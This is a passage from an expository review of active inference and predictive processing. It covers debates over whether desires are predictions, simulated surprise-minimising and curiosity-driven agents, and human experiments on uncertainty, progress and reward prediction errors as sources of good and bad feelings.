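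Sun and Firestone, following Klein, ask why she doesn't remove the error by dropping the prediction, which is easier than finding water. The commenters who suggested calling Worley's fixed predictions "intentions" had noticed the same gap. Clark's answer again depends on precision. Suppose that the brain expects a blood sugar level of 5 and senses a level of 3. If the expectation has nine times the precision of the signal, the brain's best estimate is

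(9 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 4.8,

which leaves an error of 1.8 for action to remove. If the precisions are the other way round, the estimate is 3.2 and only 0.2 is left. So a confident prediction behaves like a desire and a tentative one behaves like a belief. The same state can change from one to the other, as when a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths meets enough bad marks to revise her opinion. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that precise predictions about the position of the limbs are specially placed to produce movement, because reflexes fulfil them.

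An animal with an estimate of 4.8 believes that its blood sugar is nearly normal, and the more it "wants" sugar in this sense, the less it notices that it lacks any. But thirsty people usually know they are thirsty. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that the theory requires optimism, including expectations of adequate glucose that last throughout a famine. They cite placebo treatments, in which a confident expectation of pain relief changes responses as far down as the spinal cord and the effect varies with the patient's confidence. This is good evidence that expectations can alter the body, but weaker evidence that desires are expectations, because patients who doubt the treatment presumably want relief just as much.

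Klein objects that fixed predictions can't account for exceptions. If the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty" could never change, nobody would refuse contaminated water or keep a religious fast. Adding these exceptions to the prediction would mean it wasn't fixed, since nobody is born knowing about fasts. After enough additions, the prediction would only describe what the person does and no longer cause it.

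Sun and Firestone argue that appealing to optimism also reintroduces desires. An optimist predicts that what she wants will happen, so we can't tell which of her predictions are optimistic without knowing what she wants. A hermit's optimistic forecast is a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's is a feast with friends. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip, a thermostat and whatever else would keep every bodily variable at its expected level, and they doubt that anyone would stay. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which defends the free energy approach, also rejects this use of "optimism". An agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about getting what it expects, although seeking dull surroundings is not optimistic.

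The difficulty is clearer when people hope their predictions are wrong. Someone on her way to a party predicts from experience that she will drink too much, so she leaves her bank card at home and asks her friends to stop her. If people acted to make their predictions come true, she would drink too much, and her friends, who now expect it too, would encourage her. Similarly, people who expect their candidate to lose do not campaign for the other side.

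Active inference can handle this case if it uses one distribution for what she thinks will happen and another, *C*, for what she would like to happen. Suppose *C* gives a sober evening a probability of 0.9. If she thinks her probability of staying sober is 0.1 on her own and 0.8 with her friends' help, the risk is 1.758 on her own and 0.044 with help, so she asks for help.

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer conclude from this feature of the models that active inference is compatible with explaining action by beliefs and desires. In *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology* (2022), they argue that the formalism contains terms for what an agent desires and how strongly, even though the mathematics calls them beliefs, and they simulate agents that leave a dark room for different reasons. Their argument answers the worry that the theory has no place for desires, but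 it gives up the more radical idea that a single kind of state can serve as both belief and desire. Parr and Friston try to keep more of that idea, writing that without the belief that we will end up eating dinner we would have no reason to shop for ingredients. But a shopper needs only to want dinner and think it possible, and if she were certain of dinner whatever she did, she would not need to shop for it.

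Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press, in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (2020), side with the critics, arguing that theories built on prediction alone leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that even a perfect fit to behaviour would not show that brains work this way. In standard versions of the theory, only errors travel up through the brain's hierarchy, which is supposed to save capacity. Klein imagines opening his front door and finding an elephant. An error signal that indicates only that the prediction was wrong would leave the brain to guess again and again, while one that describes the whole difference between the prediction and the elephant would take as much capacity as a description of the elephant. He accepts that prediction errors are worthwhile in some places, such as the control of movement,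 but thinks that each case needs its own evidence.

A brain with a separate reward signal and a brain that encodes its preferences in *C* could make identical choices, so behaviour alone may not distinguish them. In *Explanatory Pluralism* (2017), Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright looked instead at the neurons that release dopamine. They concluded that the evidence supported several partial theories of what those neurons do, and did not justify replacing those theories with a single one based on free energy.

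## Simulated agents and what their designers had to supply

The designers of a simulated agent know what they put into it, whereas researchers have to infer what an animal values. For each agent, we can ask which preferences, limits and rules the designers supplied, and whether the agent developed any preference they did not supply. The best candidates for developing such a preference are agents that get no reward for winning, eating or staying alive.

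### Agents rewarded for familiar states

In reinforcement learning, a designer normally decides which outcomes earn a reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, replaced that decision with one rule for every task. They called the method surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, and its reward at each step is

reward = log p(s).

Here *s* is the current state, and *p* is a probability distribution that the program fits to the states the agent has already seen in the current episode (one run of the game). The reward is the negative of the surprise, so the agent gets the most reward by staying in states like those it has already seen.

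In Tetris, for example, the player arranges falling blocks into complete rows, which then disappear, and loses if the pile reaches the top. If one square has been empty in 90 of the 100 frames so far, leaving it empty gives a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.105, and filling it gives ln 0.1 = −2.303. A simple version of the method adds up the rewards for all the squares. Because the game starts with an empty board, a growing pile looks less and less like what the agent has seen, and clearing rows makes the board familiar again.

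The agent's actions also change the distribution, so choosing the most familiar state now may not be best in the long run. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter exposes the robot to unfamiliar states at first, but once inside, it sees much the same thing every day.

After 3,000 training epochs, the SMiRL agent played Tetris almost perfectly and without losing, about as well as an agent penalised for each loss. In two scenes from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to jump forward on a treadmill, and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Agents rewarded for novelty instead built ever more varied piles of Tetris blocks and, as humanoids, jumped off the cliff.

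These results depend on the environment. Tetris keeps dropping blocks whatever the player does, so an agent has to act skilfully to keep the board predictable, but where nothing moves, it can just stand still. Berseth and colleagues measured this difference by comparing the entropy of the states visited by SMiRL, a novelty-seeking agent and a random agent. In Tetris, SMiRL's entropy was 11.9 lower than the random agent's, while the novelty seeker's was only 1.5 higher. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL's was only 2.9 lower than the random agent's, while the novelty seeker's was 17.2 higher. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, because few are as unstable as Tetris.

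SMiRL therefore doesn't solve the dark-room problem. Its designers chose tasks in which there was no dark room, or in which reaching one was the goal. In one task, enemies chase the agent through a haunted house with a safe room they cannot enter. SMiRL did not explore enough to find the safe room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. It also needed a novelty bonus to learn a good walking gait on the treadmill. This fits Abram Demski's argument that an agent penalised for prediction error would explore too little.

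A variation on the Tetris task shows most clearly where the agent's goals come from. Berseth and colleagues loaded the distribution with a picture of a board they wanted, as if the agent had already seen it. The agent then arranged its blocks to imitate the picture, whether it showed a box or a checkerboard. The reward rule was the same as for the agent that kept the board clear, so minimising surprise does not in itself favour an empty board. In the ordinary game, the agent aims for a clear board because the game begins with one.

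The designers also choose which observations the distribution covers. Berseth and colleagues note that this choice strongly influences behaviour, and suggest that designers could use it to specify tasks without writing a reward. If the observations left out fireballs, for instance, fireballs would not surprise the agent.

### Agents rewarded for surprise

A year earlier, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, had given agents nearly the opposite aim:

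reward = −log p(next state | current state and action).

The curious agent gets the most reward when it cannot predict the results of its actions, so familiar states earn it little reward, while they earn the SMiRL agent a lot. The two rewards are not exact opposites, because the curious agent's predictions improve throughout training instead of starting afresh each episode.

Burda and colleagues tried curious agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the games' points only to measure how well the agents played. The best version of the agent scored higher than one acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in the table-tennis game Pong, their rallies grew so long that the software running the game broke down.

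The agents also avoided dying, although Burda and colleagues had taken care not to reward survival. They had removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal the aim of a game. In Breakout, for example, where the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, the agent treats death like any other event in the game. But dying returns it to the start, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little reward there.

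SMiRL and the curious agents can therefore both learn to stay alive, for opposite reasons. The SMiRL agent avoids a Tetris board that is about to overflow because such boards are unusual, while the curious agent avoids dying because it would restart in a part of the game it already knows. Someone who saw only that an agent avoided death could not tell whether it was rewarded or penalised for surprise, and might wrongly conclude that its designers had made it value survival. This result matters for theories that infer an agent's values from its behaviour.

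Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because people design games to keep players interested, so progress leads to new sights. If so, the games' designers supplied part of what made the agent competent. When points and novelty aren't linked, as in the Atari games Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent can do worse than one that acts at random.

Curious agents have their own equivalent of the dark room. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze, with a button that switched it to a random channel. The agents got rewards both for prediction error and for reaching the far end of the maze. The television slowed their learning drastically, although some eventually reached the goal reliably. The agents can't learn to predict the next channel, so pressing the button keeps producing reward. A reward for *reducing* prediction error, as in Demski's account of curiosity,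 would avoid this problem.

### Agents that choose between the two

Berseth later worked with colleagues in Montreal on an agent that can either minimise or maximise surprise. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, first built two small worlds to show why neither aim works everywhere. In a maze where nothing moved, the surprise minimiser stood still, while the surprise maximiser explored and found the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimiser caught them because caught butterflies can no longer move unpredictably, and the maximiser left them alone.

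The adaptive agent chooses one of the two aims at the start of each episode. At the end, it gets feedback on how far it changed the entropy of its surroundings from what a random agent would have produced:

feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random).

Suppose the random agent's entropy is 10. If minimising surprise lowers the entropy to 4, the feedback is 0.6. If maximising surprise raises the entropy to 13, the feedback is 0.3. After trial and error, the agent will mostly minimise surprise.

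The adaptive agent learned to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in Tetris. Its treatment of butterflies depended on how many there were. When they were scarce, a random agent caught few, so catching them made the biggest difference, and the adaptive agent hunted them. At intermediate densities, it alternated between the two aims. When butterflies were very common, a random agent caught many just by moving around. The adaptive agent then avoided them, since this made a bigger difference.

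Hugessen and colleagues gave the agent its only stable preference, which is to raise or lower entropy, whichever is easier. An observer might instead think that the agent likes butterflies when they are rare and tires of them when they are common. The feedback is a higher-order objective of the general kind that Gershman proposes.

The same simulations show that many goals have little to do with entropy. In simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout, the adaptive agent scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's points. But in Seaquest and Space Invaders, the agent trained on points produced about the same entropy as one that pressed buttons at random, so an agent that looked only at entropy would have no reason to prefer good play to bad in these games.

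### Preferences learned by counting

Active inference agents usually get their preferences directly from their designers. In a simple example from *Active inference* (2019), an agent crosses a frozen lake of nine squares to find a Frisbee. It knows that the Frisbee is on one of two squares and a hole is on the other, but not which is which. The designers set its log preference to +4 nats for a good score and −4 nats for a bad one, so success is e⁸, or about 2,981, times as probable as failure in its preference distribution, *C*. For comparison, they simulated a "null" agent that had no preferences and only explored.

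Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, tried to do without this step. Their agent, which they call Pepper, first learns how its environment works. It then starts with equal preferences for everything and updates them after each episode by counting what it has experienced. Suppose that there are three kinds of tile and that each starts with a count of 1. In its first episode, the agent sees ten plain tiles, one green tile and no red ones. If each sighting adds 1, the counts are now 11, 2 and 1, so the agent's preferences are on average

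11/14 = 0.79 for plain, 2/14 = 0.14 for green, and 1/14 = 0.07 for red.

The agent now gives plain tiles 1.70 nats more utility than green ones. It plans by minimising expected free energy, which also favours actions that provide information. But if it acts on its new preference, it sees more plain tiles, which strengthens the preference.

Sajid and colleagues tested the agents on a larger frozen lake without any reward. When the lake never changed, the agents settled in a small part of it and became increasingly confident that they preferred it. When the researchers rearranged the tiles every 20 steps, the agents explored most widely. When the tiles changed at every step, the agents explored less and went straight to one of two places, regardless of where the tiles were.

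In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and some that started next to a wall stayed there. The designers did not supply this preference directly. It is very close to the behaviour that critics of surprise minimisation predicted, with a grey wall in place of a dark room.

Whether the agents prefer the walls depends on the definition of preference. They have preferences in the thin sense, as a thermostat does. The agents on the constantly changing lake also partly meet Bennett's stricter condition. They take different routes from different starting points but end up in the same place.

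However, these preferences respond to experience differently from ordinary ones. A commuter who stands in a crowded train for an hour every day does not usually come to want crowded trains, but an agent that learned only by counting would. The count goes up whether or not the agent chose the experience or benefited from it. People can also discover that something familiar is bad for them, but Pepper can't, because it ranks outcomes only by how often they have occurred.

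Sajid and colleagues say that this kind of learning can produce preferences and habits that conflict with a person's objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. An ordinary habit seems a better comparison. Someone who sits in the same chair every evening might admit that another is more comfortable, but Pepper has a single count for what it usually does and what it likes.

The designers also chose the direction of learning. If each encounter had lowered a preference instead of raising it, the same room would have produced agents that turned away from the walls. Sajid and colleagues gave the agents a general preference for whatever is frequent, and the room determined what was frequent. They acknowledge that this gives designers little control over what an agent will prefer, and advise against using the method in self-driving cars.

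### A set point that moves with stress

Unlike Pepper, an agent with a simulated body can be in circumstances that are good or bad for it. In *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, Khan and Lowe (2024) gave an active inference agent two needs, Energy and Socialness. Each ranges from 0 to 1, has a set point of 0.7 and falls by 0.03 per step. Eating adds 0.4 to Energy if food is present, and playing adds 0.4 to Socialness if a friend is present. Food and a friend each have a 20% chance of appearing at any step, and exploring guarantees that both will appear at the next. The agent dies if Energy reaches zero.

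When a need is below its set point, the agent gets a signal that Khan and Lowe call "tummy rumble" or "loneliness". They gave the agent a preference for having neither signal, and made the preference against "tummy rumble" stronger.

They then added a simulated stress hormone based on cortisol. Its level rises when observations become more surprising and when no action is clearly better than the others. Khan and Lowe's idea was that an agent in an unpredictable world should build up reserves before it needs them, so the hormone adjusts the set point for Energy. In one version, it also slows the agent's learning about how its situation changes. (As printed, their formula lowers the set point when cortisol rises, which is the opposite of what they describe, so it probably contains a slip.)

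Each of four versions of the agent ran ten times, for up to 300 steps per run. The version without learning or working cortisol stayed alive for 41% of the time on average. Learning alone raised this to 68%, and the moving set point alone raised it to 89%. The version with both, in which cortisol also controlled the speed of learning, averaged 96%.

In the version with only the moving set point, the set point for Energy averaged 0.81. An agent with 0.81 units of Energy can last about 27 steps without food, compared with 23 for an agent with 0.7, and a higher set point triggers hunger sooner. That may explain much of the benefit. Khan and Lowe did not test an agent with a fixed set point of 0.81, so it isn't clear how much the agent gained from responding to surprise and how much from keeping more Energy in reserve. They also left out the harm that long-term stress does to real bodies.

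Surprise helps give this agent a set point that its designers did not choose. But Khan and Lowe chose the starting value and the rule for changing it, and they applied that rule to Energy and not to Socialness. If the rule had applied to Socialness, the agent might have responded to an unpredictable world by playing more, and starved as a result.

### Sensing a need and wanting to meet it

An agent with several needs must decide which comes first. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues showed in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (August 2026) that an agent can get better at this without any change in its preferences. Their agent looks for food and water on a 6 by 6 grid and monitors its hunger, thirst and suffocation, along with a dummy signal that never changes. It prefers all three needs to be fully satisfied. Each reading from its body is correct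 with a certain probability, which Grimbly and colleagues call the signal's precision, and the total precision is limited.

One agent divided this total equally, so that each reading was correct 65% of the time. Another read the signal for whichever need it believed was most urgent with 90% accuracy, which left about 57% for each of the other signals. The second agent survived to the end of 41.4% of its 60-step trials, against 19.9% for the first. A third agent, which concentrated its precision on its least urgent need, did worse than the first. The task was hard, since even an agent that planned with a perfect model of the environment survived only about 66% of the time.

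Most of the advantage seems to have come through planning. When the agent could use the sharper signal to work out the state of its body but not to evaluate its plans, it lost about half the advantage.

In October 2026, the group compared this way of setting priorities with a change in the agent's preferences (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*). The agent needs food, water and oxygen, and can die from a lack of any of them. Its food and water levels fall by one at each step. Drinking restores a third of the water range, but the agent has to go underwater to drink. This lowers its oxygen by two levels per step, so drinking for too long is fatal. On land, its oxygen recovers by one level per step.

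The first method, precision routing, again gives the most urgent need the most reliable signal. The second, preference reweighting, makes food more attractive to a hungry agent and water more attractive to a thirsty one. Unless a need is critical, the agent's log preference for each resource is 15 minus its estimate of the corresponding level. If it believes that its food level is 8 and its water level is 3, the scores are

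15 − 8 = 7 for food, and 15 − 3 = 12 for water,

so *C* makes water e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as food.

Grimbly and colleagues ran the agent on 11 arrangements of the grid. They measured survival as the proportion of a 120-step episode that the agent completed, so the figures are not comparable with those from August. Survival was 0.56 with neither method, 0.83 with precision routing, 0.67 with preference reweighting and 0.94 with both. The benefit of preference reweighting alone was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to +0.27.

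The effect of preference reweighting on survival seemed to depend on how hard the layout was. Grimbly and colleagues divided the layouts after seeing the results, and found that reweighting had raised survival by 0.36 on the five where the basic agent struggled and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. One explanation was that reweighting made the agent commit too strongly to one need, which helps an agent that is failing but harms one that is coping.

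They then tested this pattern on 72 new layouts, chosen without looking at how the two methods performed on them. They ranked the layouts by difficulty and fixed the analysis in advance. The predicted benefit did not appear on the 24 hardest layouts, where the average effect of preference reweighting on survival was −0.008, with an interval from −0.025 to +0.016. The effect was largest on the easiest layouts, at +0.190.

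The ranking was rough because the basic agent had the same survival score, 0.083, on 51 of the 72 layouts in the runs used for ranking. That is 10 of the 120 steps, or about how long a full store of food or water lasts if the agent never replenishes it. The agent also plans only three steps ahead, so on some hard layouts it may be unable to foresee reaching a distant resource, in which case a stronger preference for that resource would not help. Grimbly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

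Across the 72 layouts, preference reweighting raised survival by 0.080 on average. Precision routing also raised survival, and the two together raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. These were secondary analyses, but their results are consistent with the combined agent's high survival in the first experiment.

On the original layouts, precision routing made the agent more certain of its bodily state, while preference reweighting kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit. Reweighting also narrowed the range of bodily states the agent experienced, so it learned less about the states it rarely visited. Preferences play no part in the learning rule, but they affect where the agent goes and therefore what it can learn from.

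The comparison was not entirely even, because precision routing could improve the agent's sense of its oxygen, while preference reweighting had no oxygen tile to make attractive. Precision routing also made the body's signals more accurate, in addition to changing how much the agent trusted them. In a smaller test on six of the layouts, changing only that trust still raised survival.

These results make it harder to treat precision and preference as the same thing. Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that a prediction becomes a goal when its precision is high enough. In Grimbly and colleagues' agent, sensory precision determines how accurately the agent estimates its thirst, while *C* determines how strongly it seeks water. Either can improve survival, so survival alone would not show which an animal was using. Measuring both how uncertain the animal is about its body and how close it lets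 its needs come to their limits would give better evidence.

These simulations mostly produce strategies, such as when to drink and when to leave the water. The designers gave the agent its needs and preferences, and decided how quickly the needs grow and which levels are fatal. Whether an agent with such fatal limits could *feel* its needs is a separate question.

The table shows what each agent's designers supplied and what appeared without their specifying it. "None" under lethal limits means the simulated agent could not die.

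| Agent | Preferences | Set points | Lethal limits | Environment | Sign of the objective | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL (Berseth and colleagues) | None, unless loaded in advance | None | Set by the games | Unstable games and robot tasks | Surprise is bad | Clearing rows, dodging fireballs, keeping balance |
| Curious agent (Burda and colleagues) | None, except a goal in some mazes | None | Set by the games, but with no signal that an episode has ended | Mostly games designed for people | Prediction error is good | Competent play and avoiding death |
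| Adaptive agent (Hugessen and colleagues) | None | None, but a random agent's entropy is the standard of comparison | Set by the games | Maze, butterflies and video games | Either, whichever changes entropy more | Hunting butterflies or avoiding them |
| Frisbee seeker (*Active inference*) | +4 nats for success, −4 for failure | None | A hole that ends the episode | Lake of nine squares | Expected free energy is bad | A route to the Frisbee |
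| Pepper (Sajid and colleagues) | Equal at first, then learned by a supplied rule | None | None in the three-dimensional room | Frozen lake and a room, both sometimes changing | Expected free energy is bad, and frequent outcomes become preferred | Staying near grey walls |
| Agent with cortisol (Khan and Lowe) | No hunger and, less strongly, no loneliness | 0.7 for both needs, with a rule for moving one | Energy at zero | Food and friends that appear at random | Expected free energy is bad | A higher set point for Energy |
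| August forager (Grimbly and colleagues) | Fully satisfied needs | The full level of each need | Hunger and thirst | 6 by 6 grid | Expected free energy is bad | Faster learning about the most urgent need |
| October forager (Grimbly and colleagues) | Food and water, with a rule for reweighting them | A reference of 15 in that rule | Hunger, thirst and oxygen | 6 by 6 grid | Expected free energy is bad | Narrower experience when preferences change |

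## Experiments on what makes people feel good or bad

Unlike simulated foragers, people can report their feelings, so researchers can vary people's uncertainty, progress or money and ask how they feel. The definitions of valence predict different answers. Suppose a student waiting for an exam result learns she has failed. If valence depends only on how fast uncertainty falls, she should feel better, because her uncertainty has fallen. If it depends on reward relative to expectation, she should feel worse, unless she was already sure she had failed. Most experiments test one such prediction at a time, and many rely on people's ratings of their own feelings.

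### Does uncertainty feel bad?

De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues studied what makes people stressed in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016) by having 45 volunteers play a guessing game. On each of 320 trials, a volunteer saw one of two rocks, predicted whether a snake was under it, and got a painful electric shock if there was one. A correct prediction earned five pence but did not prevent the shock. The chance of a snake under each rock ranged from 10% to 90% and changed without warning every 26 to 38 trials. Every four to six trials, the volunteers rated how stressed they felt.

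De Berker and colleagues fitted a learning model to each volunteer's predictions to estimate what she believed, and distinguished three kinds of uncertainty. Someone who tosses a fair coin knows the odds but not the result, which is irreducible uncertainty. If the coin may be bent, she is also uncertain about the odds. If someone may have swapped the coin since the last toss, she is uncertain about whether the odds have changed. Irreducible uncertainty predicted stress better than the other two kinds did, and better than the amount of recent surprise. For a shock with probability *p*, it equals

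p × (1 − p),

which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.09 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. Its regression coefficient was 0.099, after allowing for the previous stress rating and the number of recent shocks, and an effect of that size would rarely occur by chance. However, the model that used irreducible uncertainty was the best one for only an estimated 41% of people. Physical signs of arousal followed the same pattern. Pupils widened and skin conductance rose with irreducible uncertainty, in the 22 and 37 volunteers who provided usable data.

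The ratings compare predictable stretches of the game with unpredictable ones, so they do not quite show that an even chance of a shock is more stressful than an almost certain one. The formula treats a 10% chance and a 90% chance as equally uncertain, and whenever one of the two rocks hid a snake 90% of the time, the other did so 10% of the time. Unpredictable stretches were also harder to play. At even odds, a volunteer could expect to earn 2.5 pence per trial, compared with 4.5 pence when the odds were 90% and she knew it. Some of the stress may have come from struggling to predict, rather than from not knowing whether a shock was coming.

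*Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* reports that an uncertain drop produced stronger psychophysiological responses than a standard stress test using cold and an audience. But the two tests differ in many ways besides uncertainty, so uncertainty may not explain the stronger responses.

In the snake game, stress rose and fell with the level of uncertainty, whereas Joffily and Coricelli's definition makes any constant level neutral. This counts against their definition, but not decisively, because none of the four main models that de Berker and colleagues compared used how fast uncertainty was changing. Van de Cruys's account compares progress with expected progress, so it could also explain the stress if the volunteers kept expecting to find a pattern and failed.

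Experiments with no threat of pain can test whether uncertainty itself feels bad. In 2009, Yoav Bar-Anan, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert reported experiments in which people watched pleasant or unpleasant film clips while repeating phrases that expressed either certainty or uncertainty. Both groups saw the same clips, so only the feeling of not knowing should have differed. Uncertainty made the unpleasant clips more unpleasant and the pleasant clips more pleasant. If uncertainty had a negative valence of its own, it should have made the pleasant clips at least a little less pleasant. The film determined whether the feeling was good or bad, and uncertainty made it stronger. The phrases may also have made people watch more closely, which could intensify feelings in the same way.

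The evidence on surprise is also mixed. Marret Noordewier and Seger Breugelmans argued in 2013 that surprise is slightly unpleasant at first, because it interrupts people before they have made sense of what happened. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing* reports that surprise correlated positively with viewers' enjoyment. Both can be true if the unpleasant moment is brief and the enjoyment rating covers the whole game. Surprising games are also often close, so the viewers may have enjoyed the suspense rather than the surprise.

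One explanation for these differences is that people mind uncertainty less when they expect to resolve it. *Preferences need inferences* (Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors, 2022) discusses the psychologist Paul Silvia's view that people find something interesting when it is new and they think they can make sense of it. Viewers can usually follow a surprising game to its end, but in the snake game some uncertainty remained however skilled the player was.

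### Do people like what they can predict?

If a low prediction error is pleasant in itself, people should like predictable things even when predicting them brings no other benefit. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* (Trapp, Guitart-Masip and Schröger, 2022) reviews several experiments that support this. In one, people saw artificial images. Some regularly appeared with the same partners, and the rest appeared with random ones. People later preferred the images with regular partners, although both kinds were equally familiar. In another, people searched for a target among distractors and preferred the layouts that had helped them predict where the target was.

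A third experiment suggests that the pleasure comes when people become able to predict something, before the prediction is confirmed. People saw a series of images containing hidden pairs, in which the first image predicted the second. They preferred the first image of a pair both to the second and to unpaired images. If fulfilled predictions felt good, they should have liked the second image best, because it was the one they could predict. If the next image could be any of eight equally likely images, seeing the first of a pair reduces the viewer's entropy about what comes next from 2.08 nats to zero, while the second only confirms what she expected. The result therefore fits a preference for falling uncertainty better than a preference for low prediction error. But people may also just like things that are useful to them. People in these experiments chose between images, so the results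 show how they ranked the images, not how good they felt.

Research on repetition also suggests that change matters. People tend to like an image more after seeing it several times, but Van de Cruys and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which most studies found that liking fell again after many repetitions. In another study, repetition increased liking only when the familiar items appeared among new ones. People also seem to prefer moderately blurred photographs, probably because these prompt the most guesses about what they show. Someone who simply liked low prediction error would prefer the sharpest photograph and the most familiar image. Van de Cruys and colleagues conclude that people like moving from confusion to understanding, which is easiest when something is moderately difficult.

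Trapp and colleagues propose that prediction errors could also help explain why emotional well-being tends to improve with age. On their account, older people's brains respond less strongly to these errors, which makes their feelings less negative. The evidence is indirect. Older people often show a smaller electrical response to unexpected sounds, but this may be because their brains predict better or detect errors less well. Trapp and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, including that people with less time left pay more attention to what they find emotionally satisfying.

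### Does progress feel good?

In 1991, Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson found early support for Carver and Scheier's theory that affect depends on the speed of progress. They asked people how satisfied they would be with outcomes that changed at different speeds, such as a student's rank in class. People expected to be more satisfied when an outcome improved quickly rather than slowly. But the participants were imagining these outcomes, and people can be wrong about how they would feel.

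In a 2002 experiment by John Lawrence, Carver and Scheier, participants worked on an ambiguous task and received false feedback about how well they were doing. According to this feedback, some started badly and improved, some started well and got worse, and a third group stayed about the same. All three groups received the same score in the last block, so they ended at the same distance from perfect performance. Compared with the steady group, the improvers' mood got better and the decliners' mood got worse. This is good evidence against the view that valence depends only on distance from a set point.

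This result is weaker evidence that reducing error feels good in itself. Suppose one participant scores 20, 30, 40 and 50, while another scores 80, 70, 60 and 50. If each expects to repeat her last score, the first does 10 points better than expected each time and the second does 10 points worse. A theory based on reward relative to expectation therefore makes the same prediction as one based on the speed of error reduction. *Mastering uncertainty* explains people's enjoyment of uncertain success in video games by faster-than-expected error reduction, but this explanation has the same problem. A player who wins when she was not sure of winning has reduced her error quickly, but she has also done better than she expected.

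Carver and Scheier's more unusual prediction was that people who are ahead of schedule coast, meaning they reduce their effort. Daniel Fulford and colleagues, including Carver, tested this in 2010 by asking people several times a day about progress on their own goals. Participants tended to ease off after making more progress than they had expected, but those with bipolar disorder did so less. This supports the idea that positive affect can signal that less effort is needed. But the researchers did not manipulate participants' progress, so participants may have eased off simply because less work remained.

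Studies of curiosity come closer to separating progress from reward because they can leave out external rewards. In 2021, Van de Cruys and other colleagues showed people photographs reduced to black and white patches, which are hard to recognise until people see the original. Participants guessed what each image showed, rated their curiosity, saw the solution, and rated how strong their "aha" experience was. The researchers measured an image's ambiguity by how much the guesses varied. More ambiguous images produced more curiosity and, especially, a stronger "aha". Van de Cruys and colleagues cite this as evidence that curiosity can keep rising with uncertainty, rather than peaking when uncertainty is moderate.

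In the same year, Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose freely among several learning games, one of which was random and so impossible to learn. People's choices depended partly on which games they were making progress in and partly on which they were answering correctly. This makes learning progress a plausible source of motivation. However, the study mainly measured choices, and someone can keep working at a game to understand it without always enjoying it.

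Together, these experiments favour the definitions based on how fast the error changes over those based on its size, at least for tasks people want to do well on or images they want to recognise. None tested whether people enjoy learning something quickly when it is bad news.

### Why a reward prediction error has a sign

The experiments on money and grades use a different kind of error, called a reward prediction error. It is the reward a person receives minus the reward she expected, so a positive error means that she did better than expected. If she expected £2 and gets £5, the error is +£3. If she gets nothing, it is −£2.

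Unlike a reward prediction error, a sensory prediction error doesn't mean that something was better or worse than expected. If someone expects to hear a C and hears the D above it, we could call the error positive, and we could call the reverse error negative, but a higher note is not a better one. Surprise has no sign at all, because it depends only on how improbable the note was. Trapp and colleagues therefore warn that sensory and reward prediction errors may relate differently to affect. They argue that a perceptual prediction is either correct or incorrect, and that the brain may treat being correct as a reward.

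The sign of a reward prediction error thus comes from the reward. It matters to the person because she already prefers £5 to nothing, and subtracting her expectation changes only the baseline. So an experiment in which reward prediction errors affect happiness cannot show that preferences come from minimising errors.

### Better than expected

The best-known study of these errors and happiness is by Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. While in a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three trials, they rated how happy they were at that moment. Rutledge and colleagues fitted the following model to the ratings:

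happiness = baseline + w₁ × (sure rewards) + w₂ × (expected values of gambles) + w₃ × (reward prediction errors).

The expected value of a gamble is its average payout. Each term in brackets is a running total in which older trials count for less. At the average rate of forgetting, a reward from five trials ago had 8% as much influence as one just received.

All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had more weight than expected values. On average, the model explained 47% of the variation in a participant's ratings. Total earnings had little to do with happiness. Participants began with £20 and ended with £28.51 on average, while their average happiness went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a change that could be due to chance.

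Participants might have lost track of their earnings, so in a further experiment 22 people did the task with their total always on display. The weights showed the same pattern. Another 21 people did a version that hid the outcomes of some gambles. They were happier after choosing gambles with higher expected values, even when they did not learn whether they had won. When they did learn the outcome, a higher expected value made them less happy with the same payout.

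Rutledge and colleagues also put a shorter version in a smartphone app, where 18,420 unpaid users made over 200,000 ratings. They divided these users into 92 groups of 200, and all three weights were positive in every group.

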